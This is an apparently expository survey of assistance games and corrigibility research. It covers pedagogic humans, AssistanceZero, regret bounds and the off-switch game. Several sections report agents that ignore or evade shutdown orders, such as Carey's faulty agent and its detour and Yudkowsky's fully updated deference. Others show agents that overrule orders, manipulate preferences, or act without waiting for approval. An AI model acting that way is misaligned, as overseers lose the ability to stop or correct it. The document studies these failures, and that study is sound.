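Suppose the human makes whatever is worth most by itself, as an expert would. She makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above 1/2, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. An agent that expects this responds to two staples by making 90 staples, because θ then averages 1/4. It makes 50 of each only if she makes one of each.

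The human can do better given how this agent responds. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. But the agent then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9, so the total rises from 46.92 to 51.

Making one of each leads to a total value of 51 whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 if θ is above 41/92. Making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ, which is less than 51 if θ is below 51/92. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. The agent has no reason to change its responses once it knows she does this, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

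Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 if the human acts as an expert. It rises by about 0.272 if she teaches instead, which is nearly the gain of about 0.278 that would come from the agent knowing θ from the start. She has only three messages, but the agent has only three actions, so it doesn't need to know θ precisely.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger task, in which a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot then navigates on its own from a random starting point. An expert goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the grid. A simulated teacher also visits other valuable areas. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after watching the teacher than after watching the expert.

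The AI learned most when it expected the human to be good at the task but not perfect. If it expected her to act randomly, it learned nothing from her route. If it expected her to act perfectly, many reward functions implied the same route, so she could not signal the difference between them.

### Pedagogic actions and pragmatic reading

In the grid simulation, the robot assumed it was watching an expert, even when the human was teaching. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) study an agent that expects to be taught. They call a human *pedagogic* if she takes into account what the agent will learn from her actions. An agent is *pragmatic* if it interprets her actions with this in mind, as a listener considers why a speaker chose certain words.

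The human's choice depends on how the agent will interpret it, and the agent's interpretation depends on how she chooses, which seems circular. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where her way of choosing and the agent's way of interpreting are each correct given the other. They model her as a softmax chooser who values each action by the best result the team can expect after it, including the action's effect on the agent's belief. The agent uses the same model of her in Bayes' rule to update that belief.

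In one example, the human wants soup but the agent thinks she wants salad. On her second turn, she waits. If she had wanted salad, she could have shown it by adding spinach, so a pragmatic agent concludes that she wants soup. An agent that interprets her actions literally assumes she behaves as if it already knew the recipe, and it gets the meal wrong after seeing the same actions.

The table below gives the simulated success rates with four recipes. In the first column, the human ignores what the agent might learn, and the agent interprets her actions literally. A larger β in the table means more error. Fisac and colleagues use the opposite convention, so their values have been converted.

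| Human's β | Literal human and agent | Pedagogic human, pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 97% |
| close to 0 | 71% | 100% |

Teaching makes little difference when the human's choices are very noisy. In the second column, the agent also benefits from having an exactly correct model of her.

There may be more than one fixed point. If the human has a red and a blue button, the agent could take the red button to mean the red object or the blue one, and either convention works if both players follow it. People usually match each button to the object of the same color, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer that convention.

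### If the human is not teaching

An agent may not know whether someone is teaching it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare the mistake of assuming that a literal human is teaching with the mistake of assuming that a pedagogic human is not. In their example, an agent knows that it may walk on the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

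Suppose the agent starts with a 50% belief that grass is forbidden, and the human takes the pavement. An agent that reads her literally raises this to two-thirds. An agent that assumes she is teaching becomes certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was not teaching, the agent may have become certain because of an arbitrary choice of route.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is the worse one in any common-payoff game. The proof takes three steps:

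1. The pragmatic agent's policy is the best response to a pedagogic human. With her, it does at least as well as a literal agent.
2. The pedagogic human chooses her actions to suit a literal agent. With that agent, she does at least as well as a literal human.
3. The literal agent's policy is the best response to a literal human. With her, it does at least as well as a pragmatic agent.

A literal agent with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pragmatic agent with a literal human.

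They then used data from an earlier experiment, in which sixty people crossed a grid of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and the agent had to infer which were safe. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group also earned the points that a learner would score after watching them. As the theory predicts, an agent that assumed people were teaching did worse with people who were not teaching than a literal agent did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal agent with people who were trying to teach, although this difference was not statistically significant.

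Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation harms the pragmatic agent more. Letting the agent estimate how much each person was teaching did not help. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can still lead the agent to worse conclusions about what those people want.

However, a literal agent can leave the human with no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows this with a building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the agent each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

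A literal agent assumes the human thinks only about her own block. She has to place it at the side to build the wide shape, but either position works for the tall shape, so she picks each half the time. If the agent's initial probability of the wide shape is b, seeing the block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half when b is below one third.

Suppose b is 20%. If she puts her block at the side, the probability rises to only 33%, so the agent puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top, the agent puts its block at the side and again completes the tall shape. Lazarski and Fisac call such an agent incorrigible because none of her actions leads to the result she wants, which here is the wide shape. The word has a different sense in the off-switch game.

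The pragmatic agent imagines a human who is dealing with a literal agent that occasionally makes mistakes. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because the literal agent would then be certain what to do next. So when she puts it at the side, the pragmatic agent becomes certain in one step that she wants the wide shape, however small b was.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this one round of reasoning gives an optimal equilibrium for the whole game if two conditions hold. Each possible goal must have signals that no other goal shares, and sending a signal must not reduce the reward. The office supplies game fails the second condition, because at θ = 0.49 sending the human's message reduces the reward by 0.02. When both conditions hold, the calculation takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and agent actions.

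The result also depends on the human being very rational. When b is below one third and the imagined literal agent almost never makes a mistake, the difference between her two placements becomes tiny, and only a nearly perfect reasoner would act on that difference. The researchers tested their method on this block game in simulation, without human participants.

The block game can also illustrate Milli and Dragan's ranking. If b is 20% and the human otherwise makes no mistakes, the chance of building the right shape is as follows.

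| | Literal agent | Pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Human teaches | 80% | 100% |
| Human does not teach | 80% | 60% |

The 60% arises because a human who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic agent misreads it. On these numbers, the pragmatic agent is better on average if more than half of its users teach. The literal agent fails only the people who want the wide shape, who never get it.

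### Solving a large game in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers could solve only assistance games with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an agent for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human and the agent build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block. Only the human can see the plan for the house. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1.

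One way to make an assistance game manageable is to fix a model of how the human behaves and train the agent to respond to it. The human then becomes part of the agent's environment, and the game becomes a POMDP with a single decision-maker. The method therefore does not work out how the human should teach, and the agent can learn from teaching only if the human model already includes it.

A standard reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), failed at this task. Most of the blocks the agent placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Rewarding the agent only for its own blocks helped a little, but it meant the game was no longer an assistance game. The researchers warn that such an agent might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

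AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search needs to know the result and the reward of each move, but here both depend on a plan that the agent cannot see. The network therefore produces four outputs:

- which action looks promising
- how much reward to expect from the current position onwards
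- which type of block the plan probably has at each position
- what the human will probably do next.

The search uses the last two to simulate what might happen. The table shows results with a simulated human on houses the agent had not seen in training.

| | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 71% | 200 | none |
| Best version of PPO | 74% | 191 | 7% |
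| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference to the results, so AssistanceZero's advantage does not come from extra computation during play.

The human model affects how well the agent helps real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using recordings of five people building houses. Models that maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. The researchers chose a model that combined imitation with planning and built at about the same speed as people.

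They then asked people to build the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an agent trained to imitate a human expert's assistance, and with the expert. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitating agent 1.7 and the expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero could also learn from corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

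These results show that an agent can infer a complicated goal while helping with it. The experiments didn't test whether the agent would accept being switched off. Participants also had an exact plan in front of them, which people often lack. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way, with chat messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal, but they have not tried it.

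### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

AssistanceZero has no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simpler game, repeated for T rounds. In each round, the human sees her current preference, which may differ from the last one, and acts. The agent sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then see a shared reward between 0 and 1. They start without a common code, so they have to learn what her actions mean as they play.

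*Assistance regret* measures the players' performance. It is a factor α times the total reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same T rounds, minus what the players actually earned. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round approaches zero.

Their algorithms achieve this for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. For example, if the best pair of policies would have earned 0.9 per round, the guarantee approaches 0.57 per round. Regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for announcing policy changes, regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

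The factor of 63% comes from the difficulty of choosing a good code. An agent's policy is like a menu that pairs each human action with a response, and the human picks the pair that best suits her preference. Adding a pair to a long menu helps less than adding it to a short one, which is called submodularity. Efficient algorithms for choosing such a menu can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

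Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the maximum coverage problem to show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. Suppose the agent can bring one of many trays, each with several dishes, and the human can ask only by ringing one of k bells. The agent can link each bell to one tray, so its best policy uses the k trays that together are most likely to include the dish she wants. Finding those trays is the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets that together cover as many items as possible.

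One simple method is to keep adding the tray that covers the most missing dishes. If some k trays would cover everything, then at each step some tray covers at least 1/k of the missing dishes. After k choices, the fraction of the dishes still missing is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is less than 1/e. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a better fraction is NP-hard. An efficient learning algorithm with a higher α, and with regret that grows suitably slowly, could also solve these puzzles, which would imply that RP = NP. Most computer scientists think that is false.

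The guarantee has two other limits. It applies only to a pair of algorithms, one for each player, and real people may not behave like the human's algorithm. That algorithm has to work out good joint policies and rarely change its choice, so that the agent can keep up.

The sequence of preferences must also not depend on what the players do. If an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the players may never do as well as the best fixed pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that, in a game with three preferences and two human actions, any learning algorithm can fall short of that pair by an average of at least one sixth of a point per round, however long the game lasts.

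## When the agent is wrong or certain about the objective

The results so far assume that the agent has a sound belief about the objective. This assumption can fail if the agent never considers the right objective, or if it learns until it is certain. In either case, the agent may no longer treat a command to stop as a reason to stop.

### A wrong sign in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a series of small games in which the agent may have a faulty reward function. At each step the human recommends an action, and the agent decides whether to follow it. A hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The agent infers θ from her recommendations, assuming that she gives the best advice at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random.

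The agent can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, the agent's code contains a sign error, so it calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The agent does not consider that its formula might be wrong.

With the correct formula, the agent takes the risky option only when the human recommends it. A faulty agent expects the risky option to yield either 2 or 54, so it ignores her advice and always takes it. Even if her advice is perfect, the average result for her is

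0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

She would do better with no agent at all.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the agent has started on the risky option. The faulty agent still continues, because it can treat the order only as evidence about θ, and under its formula continuing is worth at least 2 for either value of θ. It infers that the order was one of the human's rare mistakes.

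The table shows what happens when the programmers force the agent to obey shutdown orders, and when the agent can take a detour where the human cannot order a shutdown.

| Version of the game | What the faulty agent does | Average for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to obey, no detour | starts on the risky option, then shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, free detour | takes the detour | −1.05 at best |
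| Free detour, and the agent gets 100 for shutting down | shuts down, as does an agent with the correct formula | 0 |
| Detour costs 0.01, and shutting down pays the agent as much as continuing | avoids the detour and shuts down when told | 0.9 |
| Detour gains 0.01, and shutting down pays the agent as much as continuing | takes the detour | −1.05 at best |

The human gets 0.9 by always recommending the safe option and ordering a shutdown if the agent ignores her. Under this policy, a correct agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0. The faulty agent takes even a free detour, because it expects her to sometimes order a shutdown by mistake.

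Utility indifference is a technique that rewards the agent as much for shutting down as for continuing. Whether it works here depends on whether the detour gains or loses the agent a hundredth of a point. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, since the agent might find another use for the shutdown button's parts. Designers could raise the reward for shutting down to match the value of the detour exactly, but the agent would then have no reason to choose either course. If they let the human settle every such tie, the agent would defer to her whenever shutdown was possible and would have no real autonomy.

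These games do not contradict the off-switch theorems, which assume that the agent updates correctly from a correct starting point. More evidence cannot help an agent that interprets all evidence through a faulty formula. Carey adds that a wrong prior or a wrong discount rate could cause similar failures. Carey and Everitt later gave four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game agent shuts down whenever an attentive human would ask it to:

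- The agent can work out the hidden variable that plays the part of θ.
- Its decision to shut down always takes effect.
- It knows everything the human has observed.
- The human never asks for a shutdown without need.

A sign error is enough to invalidate the guarantee that an uncertain agent will accept shutdown. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when other safeguards have failed, so the button should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. He prefers a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents one of the later designs that do not rely on the agent's uncertainty.

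### When disobedience helps the human

Carey adapted his games from a model that Milli and colleagues had used to argue that some disobedience is justified. In their version, the human gives an order in every round and sometimes makes a mistake. An obedient agent follows every mistaken order, while an agent that infers the human's preferences can combine the evidence from many orders and recognise some of the mistakes.

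In the drinks trolley example, Ann orders the drink she likes less 20% of the time, so an agent that always obeys earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 per order. An agent that starts with no idea which drink she prefers follows her first order, because she probably prefers the drink she named. If she orders tea twice and then coffee, the probability that she prefers tea is 80%. The agent now expects 7 from bringing tea and −2 from bringing coffee, so it brings tea despite her order. Once it is sure which drink she prefers, it earns 10 every time and follows only the 80% of her orders that are right.

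Milli and colleagues prove that if the agent's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of the human's preferences never does worse in expectation than obeying her. In that case, the best agent obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As the agent learns, the share of orders it obeys falls towards the share that are optimal. If the human makes more mistakes, the agent has more to gain in the long run from acting on its own estimate, but it learns her preferences more slowly.

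The model assumes that preferences stay fixed. If Ann simply wanted coffee that day, the agent is wrong to treat her choice as a mistake and overrule her.

How an agent estimates the human's preferences also affects its obedience. A maximum likelihood agent picks the preferences that make the human's orders most probable and ignores the prior. If its designers cap the size of the estimated preferences, it follows the first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best one. It also makes the same choices if it misjudges β, which measures how error-prone the human is. The human's orders depend only on her preference weights divided by β, so a wrong β scales all the estimated weights by the same factor and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. An agent that averages over all possible preferences has neither property, even though it performs best when its model is right.

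An error in the list of things the human cares about is more serious. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues removed features from the agent's model or added irrelevant ones:

- **Missing features** made the agent less obedient than it should have been, and it sometimes did worse than an agent that always obeyed. For example, suppose Ann avoids caffeine in the evening and the agent's model includes only taste. The agent will take her evening orders for mistakes and keep bringing coffee.
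- **Superfluous features** made the agent more obedient. If the model also includes the colour of the cup, the agent has more ways to explain an order as deliberate. It still learned her preferences in the end, and it still did better than an obedient agent.

Designers should therefore include too many features rather than too few. Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The agent obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A maximum likelihood agent should nearly always pass this check, so frequent failures suggest that its model is missing something. In that case, the agent should keep obeying after the trial. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, agents with missing features did better with the test than without it.

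Carey describes an error that the policy would not catch. The human always chooses the better of two actions, but the agent's software records both as the same action and performs the worse one whenever the agent selects that action. The agent predicts her choices perfectly, passes the test and performs the worse action from then on. If the better action was to shut down, the agent will never shut down.

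The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate in which Milli and colleagues consider such disobedience a feature and Carey considers it a bug. Their positions are closer in practice, because Milli and colleagues want agents to decide for themselves in the long term but to err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

### Small changes to the game

Even an agent with a correct model may stop deferring if the rules change slightly. The original off-switch game lasts one round, and the human's decision takes effect automatically. A variant could last 20 rounds and let the agent decide whether to comply. In the first round, the agent proposes action A, and the human tells it to shut down. The agent now knows that A is harmful, but it thinks there is a 30% chance that another action, B, is worth 1 per round. If it stays on and asks about B, it can expect 0.3 ×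 19 = 5.7, while shutting down yields 0, so it ignores the order.

This happens because the human has only two replies. Adding a third, "not that, but stay on", solves the problem if she is rational. She would use it whenever B was worth doing, so the agent can infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing useful left to offer.

A longer game also makes her mistakes more likely, because she may have to judge a whole plan at once. If she judges each step correctly 99% of the time and one misjudged step makes her verdict wrong, she will misjudge about 45% of 60-step plans. In the earlier case with stakes of +10 and −10, the agent stopped waiting once her error rate reached 40%. She can avoid this by approving one step at a time.

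However, a user who approves each step separately must answer many more questions. Suppose a household robot takes 200 small steps a day, each with a 1% chance of causing 1 unit of harm, and answering a question is a burden of 0.05 units to her. Asking about every step would burden her by 10 units a day and prevent only 2 units of expected harm. The robot serves her better by asking only about the doubtful steps.

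Each repair thus makes another premise harder to maintain. These failures are mild, though, because the agent that ignores the shutdown order doesn't carry out the action she rejected, and the household robot still stops when she tells it to. Neither agent is corrigible by the strict definition, but few people would want a robot that asked permission to pick up each mug.

### Fully updated deference

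Learning creates a deeper problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper on corrigibility, sets it out in *Problem of fully updated deference*. His argument has seven steps:

1. The agent is unsure which of several utility functions is right, and no single outcome is close to the best for all of them.
2. It believes that human behaviour depends on the right function, and that people left to themselves would pursue that function fairly well.
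3. An attempt to shut it down is therefore evidence that its current guess is wrong, and letting people take over looks better than acting on that guess.
4. However, if human behaviour reveals the right function, the agent can also discover it by staying on and studying people.
5. Once it knows the function, it expects to pursue it better than people would.
6. It therefore prefers to stay on, learn and then act.
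7. A capable agent can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

For example, suppose three functions are equally likely to be the right one. The agent achieves 10 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing a wrong one, and people would achieve 6 without the agent. Acting on a guess is worth about 3.3 and shutting down is worth 6, so the agent defers if these are its only choices. If it can first learn which function is right, doing so is worth 10 minus whatever is lost in learning, so the agent will resist shutdown unless that loss is more than 4.

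If the agent finds the right function, people get 10 instead of 6 and have little to complain about. Yudkowsky is concerned with an agent whose learning rule leads it to the wrong function. Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about its goal, so it has a reason to consult people. Once they tell it that the colour is red, it has no further reason to listen to them.

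Yudkowsky considers two ways to keep such an agent uncertain. Designers could make it believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about the right function, but then it would have no reason to expect people to pursue that function well. They could instead give it doubts that no observation can resolve, but then it would act on the average of the remaining possibilities, as if it had a fixed objective.

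An agent that stays on to learn resembles the one Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned about, which disables its off switch and consults another source before deciding. In their one-round game, the agent gains nothing by doing this if the human is perfect and asking them has no downside. In Yudkowsky's case it does gain something, because shutdown would also prevent everything the agent could have achieved later.

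In the Gaussian model of the off-switch game, the agent defers less as it learns. It waits for the human only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). Suppose β is 1, σ starts at 8, and the noise in each observation of the human also has a standard deviation of 8. After n observations, σ² has fallen to 64/(n + 1). If the agent's best guess, μ, stays at 3, it still waits after nine observations, when the threshold is 3.2. After ten, the threshold is 2.9 and the agent acts without waiting. The threshold would fall just as fast if the agent had misread every observation.

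### Russell's reply

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, answered this objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He says the agent should start from a broad prior and narrow it gradually. As long as it can learn more, it will choose cautious actions, ask permission and keep observing. He says the paperclip AI could arise only if its designers gave zero probability to every goal except paperclips in a few colours.

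Russell also argues that staying on to observe is itself an action that people may object to, since the agent might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the agent is certain that observing does no harm, it has the usual reason to let people decide whether it stays on. If the prior leaves out the true function but includes one that gives people 99.9% of the same benefit, people would probably still do far better than they could without help.

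Carey's sign error shows how strong this reply is. Suppose the faulty agent had given a 1% probability to the formula with the minus sign, and believed that the human orders a shutdown by mistake 0.5% of the time. Her order would raise the probability that the risky option is harmful from 0.5% to about 50%. Continuing would then be worth about −11, so the agent would shut down. A very small doubt is therefore enough to make the agent obey, provided the doubt is about the part of the objective that is wrong.

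Carey had already questioned whether designers can arrange this in general. They would need an agent that is uncertain about everything that could matter, and exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems would have to approximate it, and the approximation might leave out the possibility that people are trying to point out. For example, an agent whose software treats two actions as the same cannot assign any probability to their having different values.

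Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the objectives it still considers possible. He expects this average to be far from human values for any learning rule people now know how to write. Even a perfect rule, he adds, would make correction unnecessary without making the agent accept it, so if the designers had left out a line of code, the agent would not let them add it.

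Alexander thinks the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's reply succeeds if the agent's prior includes the true objective, or one very close to it, and the agent correctly understands how human behaviour depends on that objective. The agent then defers less only as deference becomes unnecessary. But a broad prior over what people want does not tell the agent how those preferences produce behaviour.

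### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that observation alone cannot supply this missing piece. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. If Ann always takes coffee, at least two descriptions fit:

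- She prefers coffee and chooses what she prefers.
- She prefers tea and chooses what she does not prefer.

Both descriptions predict the same choice every time, so watching her for longer does not help. Even if the agent knows exactly what she would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume, any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces her behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever the agent does may leave her worse off by at least half as much as its worst possible mistake would.

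Scientists often prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that this favours some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour. For example, she might want nothing and behave as she does regardless. She might value each thing she does at the moment she does it, and so never make a mistake. Or she might dislike everything she does and always choose what she likes least. A very short program can produce any of these explanations from a record of her behaviour.

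Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts of a person are close to the shortest possible, for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that a realistic account is much longer, and support this with evidence about how variable human judgements of rationality are. A realistic account has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies, with details such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in it adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

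Inference becomes possible again with what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People must share some of these already, since they often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Researchers have tried several:

- **People usually choose better options more often than worse ones.** The softmax human makes this assumption, which rules out the tea-loving Ann who always takes coffee. It fails when errors are systematic. An agent that watches someone oversleep every morning will conclude that she wants to be late.
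- **People have particular biases**, such as giving too much weight to the near future. The agent can then estimate the strength of the bias and the person's preferences together, but it will misread any bias that the designers left out.
- **People's planning is close to softmax, and researchers can train a model of it.** The agent starts from the softmax model and adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically.

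Looking at how a person reaches a decision may help too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if he holds two particular cards, and she stays in the game even though he is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same decision. Someone who could inspect the steps might tell them apart, but only by assuming what each step represents.

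An agent that can explain a person's ordinary behaviour well may still have a reason to change that person's preferences. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that Ann's real preferences are the ones she has now, and leaving her alone is worth 10. It could instead manipulate her into wanting something very easy to supply. If the agent sees a 1% chance that this new wish counts as her real preference, and satisfying it would then be worth 2,000, manipulation has an expected value of 20 even if it is worth nothing otherwise. Armstrong and Mindermann call this overriding the human's reward function, and note that their model does not yet include a notion of self-determination that would rule it out.

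## When the agent and the human know different things

In the original off-switch game, the human knows exactly what the proposed action is worth. People who supervise AI systems often know less. A coding agent may have read files that its user has never opened, while the user knows things about her computer that the agent cannot observe. In such cases, even an agent with the right objective and sound beliefs may serve her better by not waiting for her decision.

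### The partially observable off-switch game

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side see only part of the situation. The game has four steps:

1. Chance picks a state S from a prior that both players know. S covers everything that affects the action's value, including what the human wants.
2. The human and the agent each receive a private observation, which depends on S.
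3. The players make the same moves as in the original game.
4. Both players receive a payoff that depends on S and on whether the action went ahead. In the examples below, the payoff is 0 if it did not.

The agent's policy assigns one of its three choices to each observation it might receive. The human's policy specifies whether she would allow the action after each observation she might receive. An optimal policy pair has the highest expected payoff of any pair. The human is perfectly rational, asking carries no penalty, and both players know the rules, so the only assumption the game drops is that the human knows what the action is worth.

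### A rational veto that is wrong both times

In one of the paper's examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code for the job that works properly on only one of the versions. Only the agent knows whether this is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

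| Human sees | Agent sees legacy code | Agent sees modern code |
|---|---|---|
| version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is a crash. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

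Her decision is right on both versions with modern code but wrong on both with legacy code, because she stops legacy code on the version where it would gain 3 and allows it on the version where it loses 1. Once the agent has seen legacy code, waiting is therefore its worst option, worth −0.5, compared with 0 for switching off and 1 for acting.

In the only optimal policy pair, the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits when the code is modern. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. It would be 2 if the players could combine what they know.

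The human has reasoned correctly from what she knows. Her decision can depend only on the version, and the code type reverses what the version implies about the action. The agent doesn't know enough to be right every time either, but for legacy code its choice is better than hers.

### Better information can reduce waiting

For a single decision-maker, free information never reduces the best expected payoff. Garber and colleagues use an earlier theorem on games with shared interests to show that the same is true for the human and the agent together. Making either player's observation more precise cannot lower the expected payoff of their optimal pair of strategies.

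However, it can make the agent wait less. In a second version of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Human's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version, she stops the code on 1.0 and 1.1 and lets it run on 2.0. The agent does best by always waiting, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

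If she can see the whole number, she also allows the code to run on 1.1, which is right for type B but wrong for type A. With type A, waiting is now worth (−2 + 3)/3 = 1/3 and acting is worth (1 − 2 + 3)/3 = 2/3, so the agent runs type A without asking. The expected payoff rises to 4/3. It would have risen only to 7/6 if the agent had kept waiting.

Giving the agent less information can also make it wait less. In another example, a debugging agent sees whether a programmer's code has few, some or many bugs. It does best by waiting unless there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it waits only when there are few.

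In each case, changing what the players know changes the sets of states in which they can arrange for the action to go ahead. The optimal pair uses the best available set, which may require more or less waiting.

### How a message can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues add one round of messages before the players act. Sending a message does not itself affect the payoff. Having more messages to choose from can make the agent defer to the human less, even though it bypasses her because of what it alone knows and could use the messages to tell her some of it. The extra messages cannot lower the best expected payoff, because the players can ignore them.

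The example below follows their proof with smaller payoffs. One payoff is 1.5 instead of the proof's equivalent of 1, because the published numbers produce a tie. The agent sees which of three programs it is about to run, the human knows which of four machines she is using, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| Machine | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
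| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

- With no way to send information, an agent that always waits gets approval only on machine 4, because the payoffs on every other machine add up to less than zero. Program Z then contributes 10. Running Z without asking would contribute −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5, so the agent waits.
- With two messages, the agent can tell the human whether the program is X or Y. She now allows X on machines 1 and 4, and Y on machines 2 and 4. There is no message left for Z. If the agent sends the message for Y when it has Z, she allows Z on machines 2 and 4, and Z contributes only −1 + 10 = 9. The agent does better by running Z without asking.
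- With three messages, each program has its own. She allows Z on machines 3 and 4, where it contributes 11.5, and the agent always waits again.

These are the totals over the twelve combinations:

| Messages available | Always wait | Wait with X and Y, run Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 30 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 39 | 39.5 |
| 3 | 41.5 | 39.5 |

The second message lets the human approve X and Y in more cases, but the extra approvals are wrong for Z. The agent therefore doesn't let her decide on Z, so that her answers can suit X and Y. Garber and colleagues can make X and Y as rare as they like by raising the stakes for those two programs. One extra message can then change the agent from always waiting for her decision to almost never waiting.

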